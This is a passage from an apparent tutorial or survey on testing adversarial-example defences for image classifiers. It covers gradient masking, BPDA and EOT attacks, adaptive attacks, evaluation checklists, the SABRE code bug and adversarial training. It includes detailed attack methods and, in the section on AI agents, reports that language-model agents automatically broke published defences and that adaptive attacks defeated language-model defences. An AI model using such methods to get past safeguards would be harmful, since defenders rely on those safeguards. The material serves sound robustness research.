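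Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off units in the network, so the gradient varies from one draw to the next. If the true average gradient for one colour value is +1 and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 3, one draw has the correct sign 63% of the time. The average of ten draws has the correct sign 85% of the time, and the average of a hundred has it more than 99.9% of the time. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reduced the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step.

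Carlini and colleagues suggest a check for randomised defences. The tester fixes the random choice and attacks the model again. If the attack still fails, the randomness cannot be the reason, and the attack is probably faulty.

Athalye and colleagues handle vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variables. Some defences, for example, replace an image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. An ideal defence of this kind would leave the generator's own outputs unchanged, so the attacker can search directly among those outputs without differentiating through the defence.

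### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly, under the threat model set in each defence's own paper.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack | Method |
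|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

All four rows use an L-infinity budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255. The 32.8% figure covers only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

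Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The digits jump from 0 to 1, so they have no useful derivative, and the defence's developers had to devise their own attack for testing and training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a gradual slope in the backward pass. Under their attack, an adversarially trained model with the encoding was 30% accurate, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the model weaker because the model had trained against a poor attack. The original results already included a sign that the white-box attack was weak, since it left accuracy at 80% while images transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

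The paper that introduced the resizing defence tested an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of the patterns at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the altered image fooled the randomised classifier ten times out of ten.

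PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each input image with a similar but more probable one before classification. Its developers had considered an attack on the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, but BPDA avoided both problems. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, lists incorrect gradients as a problem for newer defences that purify images with diffusion models.

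The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a similar defence for MNIST, where the attack worked on 45% of images. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed.

### Destroying gradients on purpose

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew these results and concluded that earlier defences had not gone far enough. They proposed to make the gradient undefined throughout the network. In place of ReLU they used an activation that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer's output $y$ and sets the rest to zero:

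$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a layer's output is (3.0, 2.1, 2.0) and $k = 2$, the next layer receives (3.0, 2.1, 0). If a slight change to the image raises the third value to 2.2, the next layer receives (3.0, 0, 2.2), which can be a very different input. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation that BPDA could use. They also argued that any such approximation would add errors at every layer, until the estimated gradient was useless.

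On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network kept 50.7% accuracy under the strongest of their attacks, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. They also checked whether black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, which is a known sign of masking, and found that the white-box attacks were stronger.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the black-box attacks in this test were all transfer attacks, which are often weak. When they plotted the loss close to an image, they found small plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even when they changed the image by at most 0.1% of the input range. The gradient at an image gives the slope of its plateau, not the overall slope. They therefore estimated an average gradient from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each of the attack's 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network without adversarial training and from about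 50% to 0.16% for the one with it. The activation had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

The attack takes about two million gradient computations per image, but Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack slower does not make a model more robust.

Preset attacks can also make k-winners-take-all networks look more robust than they are. RobustBench lists one, not among those that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, with a clean accuracy of 79.28%. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but one run of a PGD variant and 30 runs of Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy further, to 7.40%. AutoAttack already includes Square Attack, so much of the further drop may have come from running it more often.

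### Zero gradients in undefended networks

Masking can also arise from ordinary computer arithmetic. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The networks had no added defence, yet the gradient PGD relied on was often exactly zero. The researchers knew of no earlier case of this in an undefended model.

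The networks were extremely confident. For one marked bubble, the two scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, should give "blank" a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. That is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, about $10^{-38}$, and the computer returned zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector of correct ones:

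$$\tilde{y} - y = [1, 0] - [1, 0] = [0, 0]$$

Backpropagation multiplies everything that follows by this zero, so the input gradient is zero. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a non-zero gradient because its smaller probability, about $10^{-16}$, was still large enough to store.

Mahmood and colleagues replaced the loss with the difference between the two scores, which skips the softmax. One network, a ResNet-20, had kept 64.4% accuracy against attacks using the usual loss at a budget of 255/255, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other. With the new loss, its accuracy was 0% at a budget of 4/255.

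A model with zero gradients can still be robust, however. Another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, also had zero gradients on every image tested. Under the new loss, it still classified every image correctly at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 99.5% of them at 16/255. Masking had made the first test uninformative, but this network did resist small changes.

### Warning signs

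Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients, because none of them should occur when the attacks work properly. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports figures for all five, and the training method it proposes shows none of the warning signs. The method's accuracy under its standard test, a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, was 43.65%.

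| Warning sign | Why it should not happen | Figures for a model that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | More steps should find at least as many errors | 76.31% after one step, 43.65% after 20 |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack | 59.17% under a transfer attack, 43.65% under a white-box one |
| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget | The attacker can replace the image entirely | 0% at 255/255 |
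| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | It includes every change that a smaller one allows | 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255, 0% at 64/255 |
| Random changes succeed where a gradient attack fails | An aimed search should beat a blind one | No successes in 100 random tries per image |

The last check is the weakest in this example, because Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random tries. Carlini and colleagues add the test of doubling the number of steps, which needs no second attack. If accuracy falls further, the attack had not finished.

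These signs show that something is wrong with a test, but the cause is not always the model. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates failures due to obfuscated gradients from failures in the attack's code. In four widely used software libraries, PGD returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier image had already fooled the model. Keeping any image that fools the model fixes this.

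Signs of gradient masking do not measure how robust a model is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found such signs in two published models, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. RobustBench lists both at about 36% accuracy under AutoAttack and about 90% on clean images. They are less robust than many other adversarially trained models, but still have considerable robustness.

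### Why a clean result is not proof

Carlini and colleagues warn that some of the strongest defences do not satisfy every item on their checklist, and that a completely ineffective one could. For example, the k-winners-take-all network's developers made the right comparison, but used a black-box attack too weak to expose the problem.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still used this comparison to test classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples. It ran PGD and SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly altered inputs. SPSA was weaker than PGD for every model type but one, which the study flagged as masked. For most models SPSA used only 16 random samples per estimate, so it would probably have been weaker than PGD even if the gradients were partly masked. The flagged result is therefore stronger evidence of masking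 than the other results are of its absence.

Testers also plot the loss at each step of an attack, since a loss that jumps around or fails to rise suggests a broken search. A smooth curve is much less informative. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, one with adversarial images at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. The average loss rose similarly for both during PGD, to 0.39 and 0.44, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

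This contrast is less striking than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two models had similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%. The curves therefore matched the robustness at that budget but did not predict the collapse at the larger one. Durgule also measured how closely the gradient's direction agreed from one step to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1. Early in the attack, the agreement was 0.76 for the model that collapsed and 0.20 for the one that held up, so steady gradients did not indicate greater robustness either. The study covers one small network and 3,000 images per model, and neither model had masked gradients, so it cannot show how often such plots miss masking.

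*Auto-ART* found no single procedure that detects masking in every setting, from fixed and randomised classifiers to models that combine text and images. A tester still has to work out why an attack fails on a particular defence and change the attack accordingly, as Athalye and colleagues did.

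## Adaptive attacks: attacks designed against a particular defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. The BPDA and EOT attacks in the previous section were adaptive. PGD and AutoAttack with their default settings are not, however strong they are against other models.

### Why a fixed test is not enough

The argument for adaptive attacks has three premises:

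1. A defence is only as good as its result against the best attack that its threat model allows.
2. Attackers will learn how the defence works.
3. An attack that works well on earlier defences may fail on a new one for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.

If all three are true, a model that survives a fixed set of attacks may still be easy to fool, so a useful test must include a serious attempt to break the defence by someone who knows how it works.

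Robust accuracy is by definition accuracy against the best attack, whether or not a real attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it.

Carlini and colleagues still allow the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Some papers assume that the attacker is unaware of the defence, but Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this case, since resisting such an attacker is the bare minimum.

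Evidence from defences that purify images before classification suggests that older attacks can overestimate robustness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes such a defence, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences based on diffusion models. Its main test uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step.

### Cost, skill and comparability

One objection to adaptive attacks is that they take an expert's time and sometimes a lot of computation. But much of the time is spent getting somebody else's defence to run. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them, and a defence's own developers would not have to rebuild it. Some attacks also need a lot of memory, such as those that compute exact gradients through a purification defence, which runs a network many times in a row. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient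 Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces this memory use with checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest.

Another objection is that the result depends on the tester's skill. It does, but a lack of skill can only make the reported figure too high, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Readers cannot tell from a high figure whether the model is robust or the tester was unskilled. The planted-weakness test described below partly helps with this.

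The strongest objection to adaptive attacks is that they make defences hard to compare. If two teams attack two defences in different ways, each reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and we don't know how close it is to the true value. The defence with the lower figure may be the better one. A fixed suite of attacks is therefore useful for ranking similar models. This is a reason to run both kinds of test, but not to trust the fixed suite on a defence with a new mechanism.

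### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 most researchers accepted the argument. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that their developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defences were robust, Tramèr's team chose 13 from three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and found attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

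For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and then the code, looking for reasons the original attack might have failed. They ran small experiments to check their guesses. They began with an attack as close to ordinary PGD as possible, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails, and made it more complicated only when they had to. Their final attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques.

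A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Another was to optimise a loss that did not measure the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can produce an image that the defence handles correctly.

| Defence | How it works | First reported | After the adaptive attack |
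|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with random images and averages the scores | About 57% accuracy | 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same model without the defence |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose scores change too much under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
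| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image before classification | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Changing 14.8 pixels is typically enough, against 15 with no defence |

The first three rows are CIFAR-10 results at a budget of about 8/255, and the last is for MNIST. The Max-Mahalanobis network produced a score near 0 for its predicted class and scores near −200 for the others. These extreme scores caused problems for the cross-entropy loss, as in the ballot networks of the previous section. Dividing all the scores by a constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Rescaling does not change any prediction, so the drop suggested that the original attack had been too weak.

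Defences for language models have fared the same way: adaptive attacks got past the 12 that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined.

### One attack from start to finish

"The Odds are Odd" is a detector. It assumes that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones. Let $y$ be the class that the network predicts for an image $x$, and let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of that class's score over the score of class $i$. The defence adds random noise $\eta$ to the image many times and measures how far the lead drops on average:

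$$D_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[m_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

The defence rejects an image if the drop is above a threshold for any class $i$. The developers set the thresholds so that the defence rejects only a fixed share of ordinary images. They also tried an attack that looked adaptive, PGD combined with EOT, but its success rate stayed low.

Tramèr and colleagues first asked why existing attacks get caught. To illustrate the pattern with invented scores, suppose the detector rejects any image whose lead drops by more than 1.5.

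| Image | Lead | Average lead under noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | accepted |
| PGD | 30 | 15 | 15 | rejected |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 35 | 5 | rejected |
| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 | rejected |

PGD raises the score of the wrong class as far as it can, which gives that class an abnormally large lead that shrinks sharply when noise is added. EOT makes the wrong label more stable, but the lead is still abnormal. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just after the label flips, so noise easily flips it back. The defence therefore relies on standard attacks producing images with unusual scores, and an adversarial image with ordinary scores would pass.

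The next step was to choose a loss that rewards ordinary scores. To make the network mislabel a cat, the attacker takes an unaltered photograph $x_t$ from another class, such as a dog, and uses PGD to change the cat image $x'$ until its whole list of scores $z(x')$ matches the dog's:

$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This loss combines the separate goals of a wrong label and an ordinary lead over every other class. It is also much closer to consistent than cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is lowest for an image with an enormous lead, which is what the detector looks for, while this loss is lowest for an image with the scores of an ordinary dog.

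The attack fooled the classifier every time, but the detector still caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. It could catch them because an image with ordinary scores can still be unstable when noise is added. The defence's developers had used EOT, which was the right way to handle the randomness, but with the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT to the score-matching loss instead. The detector then caught none of the images, even though it mistakenly rejects some ordinary ones.

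If an attack fails on some images, the tester also has to check whether it has converged. That check was unnecessary here because the attack succeeded on every image. In a test of an ensemble defence, however, accuracy was 20% after 50 steps and 10% after 250, and more steps did not lower it further. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack still reduced it to 0%. Accuracy can therefore stop falling with more steps of the same attack while still well above the model's real robustness.

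This attack might not work if the classifier underneath the detector were adversarially trained, because it is hard to match another image's scores on such networks. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether that combination would resist the attack.

### The 2019 checklist

Most of the mistakes above appear on the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published a year earlier. Every item is there because it would have exposed a flaw in several real evaluations. The warning signs of gradient masking come from the same body of advice. These are some of the other items:

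| What to do | The weak evaluation it exposes |
|---|---|
| Give the attack the full defence, from input to final decision | One that attacks the bare classifier and ignores the preprocessing or the detector |
| Plot attack success against the budget until it reaches 100% | One where the attack cannot succeed at any budget |
| Use attacks that differ in kind | One with three variants of PGD that all fail for the same reason |
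| Try an attack that sees only the predicted label | One that relies on masked gradients or masked scores |
| Test with attacks that the model did not train on | One where the model resists only its training attack |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | One whose attack code does not work |
| Try any new attack on a defence that others have already broken | One whose new attack is weak everywhere |
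| Check that the defences used for comparison still stand | One that claims progress over a broken defence |
| Release the code and the trained model | One with a bug that nobody can see in the paper |

In their checklist for evaluating defences, Carlini and colleagues say that failing to state the threat model, test adaptive attacks or release code can completely invalidate a claim. Other items, such as attacking with random noise, matter only for some defences. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mindlessly, and they expected the common mistakes to change once people knew about the old ones.

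People often reduce the checklist to running one program. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist, including its advice to perform adaptive attacks, and describes AutoAttack as a response to it. It then runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. AutoAttack provides varied attacks and automatic step sizes, but it isn't designed for the model under test, so it leaves out adaptive attacks, the part of the checklist that matters most for an unusual defence.

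### Planting a weakness to test the attack

The checklist mostly looks for signs that something has gone wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test. They build a version of the defended model that certainly has adversarial examples and check whether the developers' attack can find them. For each test image, the test works as follows:

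1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last one.
2. Make a set of slightly altered copies of the image, well inside the budget, and another set of copies at the very edge of the budget.
3. Train a new last layer that labels the inner copies and the original image 0, and the edge copies 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the original image, and record whether it finds an input with label 1.
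5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, and record whether any of them gets label 1.

Every edge copy is an adversarial example for the new network, so a sound attack should succeed on almost every image. The random search in the last step measures how hard finding one is. If random changes succeed nearly every time, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is sound.

The previous section described a defence that rounds every colour value to a multiple of 16. The new network keeps this rounding step, so PGD's gradient is still zero and the attack never leaves its starting point. PGD therefore does no better than random search, and an evaluation that relies on it fails the test. An attack that uses BPDA gets past the rounding and has a good chance of passing.

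An attack on a detector needs two tests. In the first, it must find planted examples that get past the detector, as in a real attack. In the second, it must find planted examples that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first by luck, but it will struggle to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Others had already broken nine of the 11 defences concerned, so the test would have given an early warning. Zimmermann and colleagues then found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two defences and broke those defences as well. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test.

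A failed test shows that the evidence for a defence is worthless, though the defence might still work. A pass is less conclusive, because the real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. The test also needs changes for networks that do not end in a simple linear layer. Even so, it puts the burden of proof on developers, who can run it before they publish without inventing a new attack.

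### SABRE: a bug in the evaluation code

Diallo and Patras presented SABRE at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. SABRE filters noise from an image, then passes the result to an adversarially trained network. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against SABRE, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code.

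SABRE's published results already showed that something was wrong. Its accuracy was about 92.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image plain grey. On a dataset of spoken commands, it was more accurate under a 20-step PGD attack (95.7%) than on unaltered recordings (83.6%). When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper and asked it to find something suspicious, it identified both problems.

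The bug was in the attack code. The developers said that SABRE's filter was differentiable, so PGD could have used its true gradient. But their code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with the much less useful gradient of the identity function. When Carlini removed the wrapper, SABRE's accuracy on MNIST dropped below 5%, and it reached 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of seven. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

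The developers then changed the defence three times, and Carlini broke each new version:

- They added a step that rounds the input, with a supposedly smooth gradient. The gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Putting a BPDA wrapper around this step raised attack success on CIFAR-10 to 100%, on a model that Carlini had trained with their code.
- They replaced it with plain rounding to eight levels. PGD's gradient became zero and the model appeared to be 90% accurate. Removing the rounding while computing the attack brought accuracy to 0%.
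- They removed the rounding. Now PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Using BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) was a mistake in the original evaluation, but it fixed the attack on the next version of the defence. The tester had to decide whether to use it by checking what each version did to the gradient.

Diallo and Patras replied that by adaptive attacks they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that designing attacks against SABRE was outside the paper's scope. Carlini pointed out that the established meaning is an attack designed for the particular defence. SABRE's developers had run AutoAttack, but its designers describe it as complementary to adaptive attacks. The developers also argued that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model, but a white-box threat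 model includes them. Their objection to the checklist's requirement that more steps should do more damage was stronger, since some standard attack code keeps altering an image after the attack has succeeded. That could explain a small anomaly, but the defence still fails, because its accuracy falls to zero after a one-line correction.

### Can AI agents design the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues tested this claim in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) using AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Their strongest set of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences and 37% of real ones.

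Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 24 come from a self-study course and are published defences rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The other 51 are research code from 46 papers. The team started with over 600,000 papers, found 211 suitable defences with public code, and kept those they could get to run. An agent receives the paper, the code, a perturbation limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of them. A defence is automatically scored as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

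An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports how far the agents got and why they failed. The agents had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then build an iterative one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on real code at that time, completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively. Many failures had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that it did not have. Other failures were familiar. One agent needed a gradient for a step that had none, and wrote one that just added up the pixels. When a defence masked its gradients, the agents never found the right correction.

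Even a perfect attacker could not raise the 37% to 100%. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues would count as unbroken even under AutoAttack, which leaves it with 44.04% accuracy, just over half its clean accuracy. Some of the successes are also not proper refutations, because the team sometimes used simplified versions of the defences or settings that were not the best.

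The figures are also old for such a fast-moving field. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13%, although their scores on the exercises were close, at 79% and 75%. The public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so 37% is probably far below what they can do now. In March 2026, *Claudini* showed that AI agents could devise attack algorithms against language models that beat more than 30 published methods, and it proposes such automated attacks as the minimum standard for testing defences.

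Agents have also weakened the objection about cost. In the earlier version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A successful attack by an agent is as conclusive as one by a human, though a failed attempt is poor evidence that a defence is robust.

### A defence from 2026: oscillatory predictive learning

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.81%. The adversarially trained model at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard scores 73.71%, but on a different test. Training took about 358 times less computation than for that model, because it used no adversarial images.

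The network is a version of AKOrN, an existing design whose units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit holds a vector of length 1, which in the main model is a point on a circle. The vectors start in random positions, and over three rounds of updates each one rotates and its neighbours pull on it, while the image drives the whole system. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Habibi and colleagues suggest that an attacker's small change has little effect because the neighbouring oscillators pull the network back to a consistent state.

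The evaluation does well on several items of the checklist:

- It names its budgets and reports clean accuracy.
- It averages gradients over 20 random starting positions, as a randomised model requires.
- It increases the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20, 50 and 100. Accuracy falls from 79.80% to 77.90%, 76.51% and 76.10%, so the attack had nearly converged.
- It tests the parts separately. An ordinary network with the same pretraining has 0.17% robust accuracy, and AKOrN without pretraining has 64.98%.
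- It runs Square Attack, which left 81.81%. This was weaker than PGD, as a gradient-free attack should be.

The Square Attack result is less reassuring than it looks because the attack is gradient-free, and Carlini and colleagues warn that such attacks do badly against randomised models like this one.

The transfer attack is a more serious problem. Habibi and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and gave the resulting images to their network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%, lower than under the white-box attacks. The same happened with an L2 budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 78.52% under the transfer attack and 82.11% under the white-box attack. This is one of the warning signs from the previous section, and a strong one here, because images from an ordinary network usually have little effect on a robust one. They reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only 1.3 points,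 compared with 16.2 for this one.

The robust accuracy of this network is therefore at most 70.59%, which is below the headline figure. Combining the transfer attack with PGD image by image would give a robust accuracy between about 60% and 70.6%, depending on how many images both attacks fool. The benefit of the pretraining also shrinks, from 11.65 points under the main test to about 5.6 points if each network is judged by the strongest attack reported for it. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the robust accuracy further.

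None of the reported attacks was designed for this network. The main test, a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, consists of two variants of PGD. All the L-infinity attacks use a budget of 8/255, so the results don't show whether accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. Some of the comparison figures come from diffusion purification, where later attacks have reduced the accuracy of several defences.

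When Habibi and colleagues gave each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They conjecture that two dimensions leave an attacker too little freedom to push the oscillators apart, but the two-dimensional version may merely make gradients hard to use. An attacker could check this by averaging gradients over many points near the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did for the k-winners-take-all network, or by transferring adversarial images made on a similar oscillator network instead of an ordinary one. The planted-weakness test would also be easy to run, because the classifier sits on top of an encoder that can stay unchanged.

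## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked versions of its training images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a one-step version in 2014. The models at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking use a stronger version or build on a network trained with one. Both of the ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken also relied on adversarial training.

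### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation trains the network. If the true value of the objective were close to zero, almost no allowed change could fool the network. But PGD may miss the worst change, so a low measured value does not guarantee robustness.

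For the linear classifier in the first section, the inner problem has an exact solution. The attacker can shift the score by up to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so training has to keep the correct class ahead by more than that amount, either by increasing the lead or by shrinking weights that add little to it. Deep networks have no such formula, so the attack has to run during training.

Updating the parameters requires the gradient of the maximum with respect to $\theta$. By Danskin's theorem, this is the ordinary gradient at the attacked image, with the worst change held fixed. A small change in $\theta$ also moves the worst change a little, but the loss is already at its maximum there, so to a first approximation the move has no effect. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD does not find the exact maximum, so the theorem motivates the method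 but does not prove that it works. As experimental evidence, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily when they trained this way.

### The training loop and its cost

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven PGD steps against the current network, changing each colour value by 2 levels per step.
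3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Update the parameters and discard the attacked images.

The attack starts from scratch each time an image is reused, because the network has changed since. Each update takes eight gradients, seven for the attack and one for the parameters, compared with one in ordinary training.

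Recent recipes use ten attack steps and TRADES, a loss that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation in forward passes, each a single run of the network on an image. The ten attack steps take the equivalent of 20 passes, the unaltered image takes one more, and the final update takes 6 because the loss uses both versions of the image. The total is 27, compared with about 3 for an ordinary update.

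Adversarial training also needs a larger network than ordinary training does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of that size could be accurate after ordinary training.

### One-step training and its sudden failures

Replacing PGD with FGSM saves computation because FGSM needs only one attack gradient per update. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, a network trained with FGSM learned to classify FGSM images but had no resistance to PGD and did badly on unaltered images.

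The cause is the gradient masking described earlier. Suppose that, in the direction FGSM chooses, the loss peaks at a change of 4 levels and is low again at 8. FGSM moves 8 levels in one step and produces a harmless image. PGD moves 2 levels at a time and stops near the peak, where the network makes a mistake. Training on FGSM images never corrects that mistake, because none of those images are near the peak. At small budgets the loss is close to linear, so the two attacks find similar images and training with one step may be enough.

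A network may gain robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose nearly all its accuracy under PGD within about one epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM jumps. Researchers call this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. A developer who tested only with FGSM would mistake it for a large gain in robustness.

Some methods can delay or avoid catastrophic overfitting. *Fast is better than free* (2020) starts FGSM from a random point, and RobustBench lists its 18-layer network at 43.21% robust accuracy. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) penalises changes in the gradient's direction near the image, and reaches 43.93% on the same architecture. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses each backward pass to update both the image and the parameters, and its 34-layer network reaches 41.47%. These figures are close to the 44.04% of Mądry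 and colleagues and took much less computation, but they are about 30 points below the current record.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that training with fewer than seven attack steps often produces masked gradients unless developers take special care. They found no significant improvement from using more than ten.

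### Why the gains have held up

Adversarial training normally leaves the network's architecture unchanged, with no added rounding step, random choice or long chain of computations, so an attacker can compute the gradient in the usual way. Training also discourages gradient masking to some extent, because the masking would have to work against PGD for several steps in a row, from a new random starting point each time.

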